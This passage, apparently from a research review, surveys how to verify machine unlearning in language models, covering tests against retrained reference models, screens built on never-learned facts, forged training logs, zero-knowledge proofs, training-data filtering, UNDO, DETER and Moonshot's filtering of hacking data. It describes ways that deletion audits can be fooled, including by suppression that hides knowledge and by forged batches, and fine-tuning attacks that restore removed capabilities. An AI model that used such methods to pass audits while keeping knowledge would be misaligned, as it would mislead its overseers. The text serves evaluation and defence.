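In the median family of the five, two rebuilt references differed by at most 0.93 nats for nine facts in ten. Across the families, this figure ranged from 0.82 nats to 2.92 nats. The highest value was for the Qwen models, where one reference could make an answer about 19 times as probable as another did. These estimates are rough because each family had only three retrainings. Still, a difference of this size on a single fact is weak evidence of residue, although the same difference averaged over many facts could be strong evidence.

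According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), unlearned models typically vary more than retrained ones, and results can depend heavily on which trained model the unlearning starts from. Many studies start from only one, so their results may not hold for another model trained in the same way.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the order of training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion weights on four sets of data in sequence. They varied only when each model learned to refuse harmful requests, then applied the same unlearning to those refusals. Without the refusal stage, every version has the same three stages in the same order, so all the unlearned versions should match the same retrained model. Yet they diverged. In a Llama model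 with a billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 nats if the model had learned them first, but by only 0.2 nats if it had learned them last.

They prove a similar result for a simplified linear model. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference in weights between two models trained on the same data in different orders. After $t$ steps of gradient ascent, the difference is

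$$\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta_0,$$

where $I$ leaves the difference unchanged and $M$ depends on the forget set and the step size. In the directions that the forget set affects, every step multiplies the difference by more than one. A factor of 1.1 would make it about 117 times larger after 50 steps, so the two models cannot both stay close to the same reference. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone. Methods with a retain term, such as gradient difference, fall outside it, so the impossibility is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

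### Testing the usual standard with invented facts

Yang and Yeung used reference models to test the checks as well as the unlearning methods. They took nine small open models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, and taught each one eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. They repeated this with five random seeds, for 45 combinations of model and seed. For each combination, they also trained a reference model on the same sequence of text without the four facts to be forgotten. Simply restoring the model from before this training would not have worked, because it would have lost the facts to keep too.

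They then applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO with retain terms, at various strengths. This produced 820 candidates, 16 or 20 for each combination.

A common way to judge such candidates is to compare their predictions with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Candidates that did well by this standard still held the facts they were meant to forget. Their loss on reworded facts was 2.82 nats below that of a model that never learned them. This gap is an average of 948 measurements across the 45 combinations, with an uncertainty range of 2.48 to 3.16 nats, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain it.

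One of the five methods trains a model to imitate an earlier version of itself on questions about the forgotten facts. Its candidates did well on the familiar phrasings, but none passed the strictest version of the tests, because they could still answer reworded questions about those facts. A much closer match can also be misleading, since the student model copied a reference's outputs almost exactly but relearned Korean faster than the reference learned it.

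### Pass marks that the reference model failed

Yang and Yeung also tried fixed pass marks. A candidate had to pass a screen for remaining knowledge, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it was meant to keep, and pass a delete-and-reacquire test.

For the delete-and-reacquire test, they taught each candidate the forgotten facts again, then measured how far its predictions were from those of the model before unlearning, both on the facts to keep and on ordinary text. If unlearning had removed only the four facts, teaching them again should have restored the earlier model, but damage to anything else would have remained. This is like uninstalling a program, reinstalling it and checking that the rest of the computer works as before. The test looks for damage rather than residue. A model that had forgotten nothing should in principle do well, so the test has to be combined with the screen.

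Only three of the 820 candidates met all the requirements. The reference model also failed in 44 of the 45 combinations, so the candidates' low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the methods are bad. The reference model met the requirement for retained facts in 11 combinations and the requirement for reacquisition in seven.

The marks were too strict for these models. Even the models from before unlearning, which had just learned the facts to keep, met the first mark in only four combinations. In 31 combinations, teaching the facts to be forgotten to a model that still knew them moved it more than 0.5 nats from its starting point. Most of this movement came from the extra training itself, and it grew with the number of steps. With 15 steps, three of the five families stayed within the limit, but the OLMo model exceeded it at every length tried. A tester who had not run the reference model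 through the same checks could easily have blamed the unlearning methods for the failures.

### A screen that uses never-learned facts

The screen for remaining knowledge held up much better, and it doesn't need a reference model. It compares the forgotten facts with invented facts of the same kind that no model has ever seen. For each fact $i$, it calculates

$$\Delta_i=L_C(i)-L_0(i),$$

where $L_C$ is the candidate's loss on reworded versions of the fact, and $L_0$ is the loss of the base model from before any of the facts were taught.

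Suppose the base model has a loss of 9 nats on both a forgotten fact and a never-learned one. If the candidate's losses are 6 and 9, the values of $\Delta$ are −3 and 0, which suggests that the candidate retains some information about the forgotten fact. General damage from unlearning would raise both losses, so the comparison would largely cancel it out. The screen rejects a candidate if its $\Delta$ values are significantly lower for forgotten facts than for never-learned ones.

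Yang and Yeung tested the screen's reliability by running it on models whose condition they already knew, much as Kaleem did with probes. They used wordings they had set aside for this test. The table shows how often four of these models passed the screen.

| Model | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Model that knew the facts, before unlearning | 0 of 45 |
| Reference model | 44 of 45 |
| Model with questions about the forgotten facts diverted to the base model | 10 of 45 |
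| Model with the forgotten answers' scores lowered by 10 | 28 of 45 |

The results for the first two models were excellent, but the other two still contained all the facts. The screen often caught the diversion because answers about the forgotten facts came straight from the base model, so their values of $\Delta$ were exactly zero. Further training had shifted the values for the never-learned facts. A system that diverted questions about every unfamiliar name would probably avoid this mismatch.

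The screen missed most of the models with lowered scores because it detects only forgotten facts that are too likely. Subtracting 10 from a token's score can make the answer less likely than an answer the model never learned.

Of the 820 candidates, 322 passed the screen. Only 28% of those were within retraining noise (taken here as 0.93 nats) of the never-learned level. Passing therefore means only that the screen did not detect remaining knowledge.

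### How many comparison facts are enough?

A screen can also pass every candidate because it has too few facts to reject any of them. Suppose a tester has four forgotten facts and four never-learned facts, and ranks all eight by $\Delta$. There are

$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

ways for the forgotten facts to be distributed among the eight ranks. The strongest evidence of remaining knowledge would be if they took the four lowest ranks. If forgotten and never-learned facts did not really differ, this would happen by chance once in 70 times, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

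That would be enough to reject one candidate at the usual 5% level. But a tester who checks 20 candidates is more likely to see an extreme result by chance, so the screen uses a correction for multiple tests. To reject anything, at least one candidate must have a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less, which is one in 400. With 70 possible arrangements, no candidate can reach this, however well it remembers the facts. In general, with $m$ forgotten facts, $n$ comparison facts, $K$ candidates and a significance level of $\alpha$, the tester needs

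$$\binom{m+n}{m}\;\ge\;\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

With 16 comparison facts there are 4,845 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002. Yang and Yeung's screen rejected none of the 820 candidates when it used four comparison facts, but rejected 498 when it used 16. Eight comparison facts would have met the minimum, since they give 495 arrangements.

Adding comparison facts takes little work because no model has to train on them. Adding forgotten facts would also help statistically, but it would change what the model has to learn and forget. The bound shows only that rejection is possible, and with just four forgotten facts, the screen could still miss a small amount of remaining knowledge.

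### Why a test needs the verdict "uncertified"

A test that can only pass or fail a model will give misleading verdicts when it can't determine whether unlearning worked. The version with four comparison facts would have passed all 820 candidates, including those that plainly retained the facts they were meant to unlearn. It should return "uncertified", meaning that it has neither confirmed nor ruled out successful unlearning.

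On the TOFU benchmark, the same screen failed in the opposite direction. It had plenty of items, 40 forgotten and 40 never learned, but it rejected all 16 candidates in every run. TOFU's answers are partly predictable from their style. Even the reference model's loss on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, versus about 8 nats on comparable questions that no model had seen. A model could therefore match the reference and still fail the screen, so a rejection is weak evidence about whether unlearning worked.

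Yang and Yeung prove, under strong assumptions, that this problem affects any method of choosing a candidate without a reference. Such a method can work reliably only if the reference model's level of forgetting can be worked out from other measurements. That is possible for arbitrary invented facts but not for facts that the retained data imply. To recognise implied facts, a tester can give the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and compare its loss on the fact with that of the model that learned it. A small difference suggests that the fact can be inferred. In a controlled experiment, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference model and the model that had learned the facts.

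Yang and Yeung also replaced the fixed pass marks with limits based on the reference model and on how much retraining varied in each model family. With these limits, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations, and the other 30 combinations got the verdict "uncertified". However, 29 of the 38 were Qwen models, which had wider limits because their retraining varied more. Under the narrowest limit, 0.82 nats, only four candidates passed. A less repeatable reference therefore makes the test easier to pass, which is a good reason to report the limit alongside the verdict.

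Even with these limits, the model with lowered scores passed every check that did not involve further training in 12 of the 45 combinations, because the penalty happened to bring its answers close to the reference model's level. Adjusting the penalty for each model could presumably raise that number. Yang and Yeung point out that a relearning test would expose the suppression, since the model still has all the facts.

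### Can training records prove that a provider deleted the data?

A provider could offer its training log as evidence of deletion. The log lists the weights at each stage and the batch of examples used for the next update, so an auditor can repeat some of the updates and check that they produce the recorded weights.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither the weights nor such a log can prove that a provider left out certain data. Each update depends on the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Two examples that push a weight by +3 and −1 average +1, as do two that push it by +2 and 0. A provider could therefore keep the old model and replace every batch that contains the deleted record with another that produces almost the same update. The new log would seem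 to show that the model had never trained on the record.

A real model has far too many weights for an exact match to be likely. But the averages of large batches vary less, so close matches become easier to find. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from a single example, the probability that the average over $b$ examples differs from its expected value by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most

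$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They reproduced individual updates with an error of about $10^{-6}$ by randomly sampling other batches of 1,000 images. They conclude that a provider can prove only that it used a particular algorithm, and only if outsiders can check the process.

Later work suggests that current forgeries are easier to catch than this implies. An auditor has to allow some error, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. For the same kind of network and batch size, it was about $10^{-8}$ on one type of graphics chip and $10^{-7}$ when they repeated the update on another type, so an error of $10^{-6}$ would still stand out.

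When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at the higher levels of numerical precision tested, and about 100 times at the lowest. Replacing one example in a large batch sometimes produced an error close to the honest one, but the results varied greatly during training, and a forger has to replace the example every time it appears. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a theoretical reason to doubt that forgery would succeed. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an example chosen at random rather than designed for the purpose is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery.

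Choosing how much error to allow is still difficult. In one setting, Suliman and colleagues found errors of up to $10^{-6}$ when they checked an honest log on a different chip, so an auditor with a limit of $10^{-8}$ would have rejected it. They report that other researchers want auditors to accept no error at all. That is possible with the original hardware and software, but an outside auditor often won't have them.

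Thudi and colleagues are right that you can't tell from a model's weights alone how it was trained. They go further and conclude that it makes no sense to define unlearning by the resulting weights. That conclusion matters for privacy requests, but less for dangerous capabilities, where the concern is what the model can still do or quickly relearn. Similarly, someone checking a disk for a leftover program wants to know whether the program is there, not whether anyone ever installed it.

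### Planted markers and evidence made to order

Users can also plant a marker in their own data before training. They might add a small pattern to their photographs and give all of them the same wrong label. A model trained on these photographs learns to give that label to any image with the pattern, and should stop doing so after it has unlearned the photographs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, includes such markers among the methods that depend on data inserted in advance.

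This requirement is awkward because people seldom know before training which data they will later want removed. A marker may also disappear without the rest of the data. *TAPE* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy on marked examples fell to 0% while its accuracy on the genuine data it was meant to forget was still around 80%. Its accuracy on test data was also around 80%, so a reference model might have done just as well on the genuine data. Even so, the experiment shows that a provider could remove the marker's unusual pattern, which is probably easy to unlearn, with little effect on the data the user cares about.

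Providers can also produce their own evidence. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) measure how far unlearning lowers the log-probability of each answer, and call a method auditable if this drop separates the deleted data from the retained data. None of the 11 methods they tested on TOFU was auditable while also forgetting well, keeping other knowledge and hiding from outsiders which data the provider had deleted.

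Their remedy first trains the unlearned model until the drop on the deleted data averages about 6 nats per token. The service then drafts its answers with the original model and discards any draft with too large a drop. By their measures, the system is as auditable as a retrained model and reveals no more about the deletion. But the original model still contains everything it learned. The audit shows that the provider can tell which answers to withhold, which is suppression by the definitions used here.

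### What a cryptographic proof can establish

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to retraining. The provider first commits to its training data, so it can't change the data later, and then adds a hidden set of switches that turn off chosen records, labels or parts of a record in every update. The proof shows that the new model came from training with those switches off.

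A provider that chooses its own training batches can pick ones that imitate the deleted record, so a correct proof of training does not by itself prevent forgery. Wang and colleagues therefore require a publicly checkable random process to choose the batches. This makes forgery much less likely but doesn't help if the remaining data contain a near-copy of the deleted record. For that case they propose a second proof, which flags records that have almost the same effect on the model.

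Proving that a large model was completely retrained still takes far too much computation. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a much smaller operation was carried out. In its setting, a company's model runs on people's phones, and each phone adapts the model to its owner's private data. To make these models forget something, the company sends the phones a list of weights to set to zero. Each phone zeroes those weights, adjusts others to protect what the model learned from its owner, and proves that it did both.

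Producing the proof for an image classifier took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory. Maheri and colleagues report that this is more than ten million times faster than proof by retraining, which would therefore take over 2,000 years. They also tried the unlearning method on a language model with 125 million weights, and it recovered about 70% of the original accuracy.

The proof shows that the phone changed the weights as instructed, but not that those weights held the knowledge. Similarly, a signed record that an uninstaller ran to the end would be accurate even if its list of items to remove was incomplete. The experiments with planted facts suggest that finding the right weights in a language model is much harder than zeroing them.

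A stronger claim would rest on both a proof that the provider followed a procedure and a theorem that the procedure works. Certified unlearning offers such theorems for some methods, such as fine-tuning a model on the retained data while adding carefully measured noise. Zhang and colleagues extend these guarantees to limit how much a model could recover if someone changed its weights by a given amount. Thudi and colleagues note that an outsider would still have to check that the provider had used the certified method. For language models, the theorem is the harder part because, according to Yang and Yeung, existing guarantees do not carry over when unlearning can change all of a model's weights.

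## Does building a model without the capability leave less behind?

Keeping facts about a subject out of training leaves less behind than unlearning them later. A model that never trained on the subject usually takes far more work to teach than one that unlearned it. The advantage is less clear for skills, which a model can pick up from material that the developer wants to keep. The main drawback is the expense of repeating all or much of the training.

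Building a model without the capability resembles wiping a disk and installing only the wanted programs. If the developer could find and delete every relevant document before training, the result would be a reference model and so would meet the definition of removal. In practice, filters miss some documents. A developer may also start from older weights already trained on the material, much as Lenovo's firmware put software back after a clean installation.

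### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

To build the filter, they used another language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A word search then flagged the roughly 8% of training documents that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter deleted every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

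| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing gives about 25% on all three tests. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the full WMDP biology test, so the researchers left out of the multiple-choice test any questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second test, the model is given each option separately, and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on this second test but about ten points above chance on multiple choice, probably because the options still helped them somewhat. An unlearned model that scored 35% on the multiple-choice questions might therefore have none of the capability left to remove.

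O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after training. The researchers note that others had undone such protections within several hundred steps. They also trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. One would expect this result if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge for the training to uncover.

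The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and running it longer would cost little more. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, since creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000. Genuinely dangerous data might cost more, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

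The researchers also added documents with false information about the subject, expecting them to make the correct facts harder to learn. The documents made the models slightly slower to learn the subject but often raised their scores. False documents should not teach correct biology, so the models had probably become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

Filtering seems to work less well for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of the documents. A model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without knowing any particular fact.

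### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could read the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

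This isn't residue, because a reference model could use the abstract too, just as a clean computer will run a program from a USB stick. But it does limit what filtering can achieve if the model can search the web or the user already has the relevant documents.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models bad at using the abstract as well as at recalling the facts. Models with both defenses therefore resisted a supplied abstract better than filtering alone did, and further training better than circuit breaking alone did. However, no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

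O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for questions that a single abstract can answer, but less so for a long task, where the model might find, combine and apply information from many documents that the user could not understand alone.

A hosted model's ability to use supplied facts can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The provider could then withdraw access without changing the model.

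### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Lee and colleagues found that a student with random starting weights could copy a reference model's behaviour without becoming unusually quick to relearn the missing capability. But a developer who has a reference model doesn't need to copy it, so the researchers had the student copy an ordinary unlearned model instead.

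The method first suppresses the capability in the original model, then trains a new model to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. The training text can include the material to be forgotten. Given a Korean sentence, for example, the new model learns to copy the suppressed model's poor predictions rather than to predict the actual next word. The developer only has to label enough examples for the initial unlearning, which was less than 0.01% of the training data in the Korean experiment.

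They tried this after gradient difference, RMU and a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability on text from the forget set. In every case, the student relearned the capability more slowly than the unlearned model did, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

How well the student resisted relearning depended partly on how well the original unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU did worse on both, at 62% and 6.8%, and the student that copied the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

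Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They call this UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the noise drawn for it is 0.2. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from entirely random weights. The size of the noise mattered less than $\alpha$, and even shrinking the weights without adding noise could work.

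The student then copies the undamaged unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once. Lee and colleagues measure how much this helps by

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is each model's performance on the forgotten capability after relearning. If the unlearned model returns to 80% accuracy, the filtered model reaches 20% and the UNDO model reaches 35%, the robustness is (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75.

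More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, $\alpha=0.2$ already made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. This figure counts training steps, so it somewhat understates UNDO's computation, because each step also runs the unlearned model to get the outputs to copy.

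So UNDO saves some of the compute needed for retraining, but not most of it. It also avoids having to filter an entire training set accurately, which Lee and colleagues argue is impractical. *Deep Ignorance* weakens their argument in the case of biology, since its filter ran in about a day and a half on 80 chips. The argument is stronger for models that already exist and for capabilities that are hard to recognise in text.

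UNDO was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made model. Lee and colleagues used it, with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise, to remove the WMDP biology and computer security material. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. Many developers already train small models to copy large ones, so they could apply unlearning to the large model first with little extra work.

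### Suppressing a subject throughout training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during the original training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the most medical fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on text from the most medical quarter of what they had removed.

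Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but it did little general damage here, perhaps because the ordinary training kept restoring useful predictions on other subjects.

To test resistance, Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without a filter. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. They applied RMU to the filtered model after training. "Word-level filtering" removes individual medical tokens rather than whole documents.

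| Model size | Filtering | Filtering + RMU | Word-level filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. The damage to other abilities was fairly small. The DETER model's loss on general text was 0.01 nats above the unfiltered model's, though it did worse on biology questions than the model with filtering alone.

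The absolute numbers are much less reassuring. The filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and DETER after about 0.01% as much text as in its original training. Filtering resisted 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model learns how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts, and used larger models trained on far more text.

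DETER's advantage also depends on the measure. At the end of a longer attack on the two largest models, DETER still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions, as intended, but word-level filtering had become as resistant as DETER on those questions. The factor of 20 therefore applies to predicting medical text and may be much smaller for answering medical questions.

### Harder to teach than a never-taught model

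If DETER had only prevented the model from learning medicine, the model should have been about as easy to teach as one that had never learned any. The filtered model is the closest comparison, and the DETER model needed 20 times as much training as it did. Something in the DETER model's weights must be slowing the training down.

That helps a developer who wants to make an attack more difficult, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. Similarly, the locked files that some Mac users made to keep ZoomOpener out didn't show whether another copy was already on the disk under a different name.

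These models could have learned medical knowledge from documents that the classifier missed. They trained normally on those documents, and the gradient ascent used only documents that the classifier caught. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the ascent can counter this learning only if its effects extend beyond the documents it used. They leave open whether the method reduces the remaining medical knowledge or changes how the model organises it.

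Two of their other experiments suggest that a model's resistance to being taught is different from ignorance. One delayed the gradient ascent until 60% of the way through training but kept the number of ascent steps the same. The model had longer to learn from documents the filter missed before the ascent began, yet it became slightly harder to teach. At 521 million weights, it needed 16 times as many tokens as a model trained with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when the ascent ran from the start.

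The other experiment compared shared and separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary training and gradient ascent. The optimiser keeps these averages and uses them to turn gradients into weight changes. When the averages were shared, the smallest model seemed to have forgotten medicine much more thoroughly. Its loss on medical text was 10.99 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when they were separate. But both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to catch up as filtering alone did. With shared averages, nearly all the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

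An attacker might also find a way around whatever slows the training. Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker the best of several learning rates and schedules, but they did not try every kind of attack. Adding Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts could show whether particular medical facts were still in the weights.

### A released model with less hacking data

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developers had filtered out hacking material in some stages of training. The model's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models have. Anyone can download the weights and train the model further.

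Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company identified two sources. One was security content in the general text used in mid-training, a stage between the initial training and the final adjustments. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

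To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test, in which the model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
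| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

If the two versions of K3.1 Pro were otherwise alike, removing the data doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model can still attack most of the programs in the test.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had not promised to remove the ability. Judged by its stated aim, the cuts made a difference, because they moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it on this test, but 81% is still very high for someone defending the software under attack.

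### What could explain the remaining 81%?

The filter may have missed relevant material. Ordinary programming data can teach a model about security without mentioning attacks, for example when a correction to a program reveals what was wrong with it. A filter strict enough to remove all such examples would also remove much of the data that makes the model good at programming.

Some of the ability also came from before the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the new model is not comparable to a clean installation. K3 already had considerable ability. In tests by British and American government institutes, published by NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. Image classifiers can similarly inherit features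 from the model they started from, even when later training leaves out the category.

General skill is another plausible explanation. To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about it, run experiments and correct its mistakes. Moonshot kept training K3.1 Pro on programming tasks that need the same abilities, and the model improved at those tasks as well. Maier concludes that the ability to attack software emerges from general training. That is reasonable, but security data left in the training set by mistake would produce the same pattern.

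The model may also have worked out techniques it was never taught, which is called re-derivation. The test gives it ample opportunity to do so, since it has the source code, a hint and three attempts. Re-derivation is like deducing that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but may take many more steps.

Only some of these explanations count against a claim of removal. A reference model trained without any security material could still have general skill and re-derive techniques, so neither ability would count as residue. Knowledge from missed documents or from Kimi K3 would count. Moonshot's percentages cannot separate residue from these other abilities, because all the models it compared had probably learned some security material.

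A better comparison would need a model of similar general ability that had never trained on security material at any stage, which would be extremely expensive to build at this scale. Cheaper experiments could still narrow the possibilities. Testers could remove the hint or limit how long the model may reason. A large fall in the score would suggest that the model was working out the attacks rather than recalling them. Testers could also fine-tune the released model on a small amount of security data and measure how quickly it regains the missing 9.5 points. If a few hundred examples were enough, anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply reverse the effect of the filtering.
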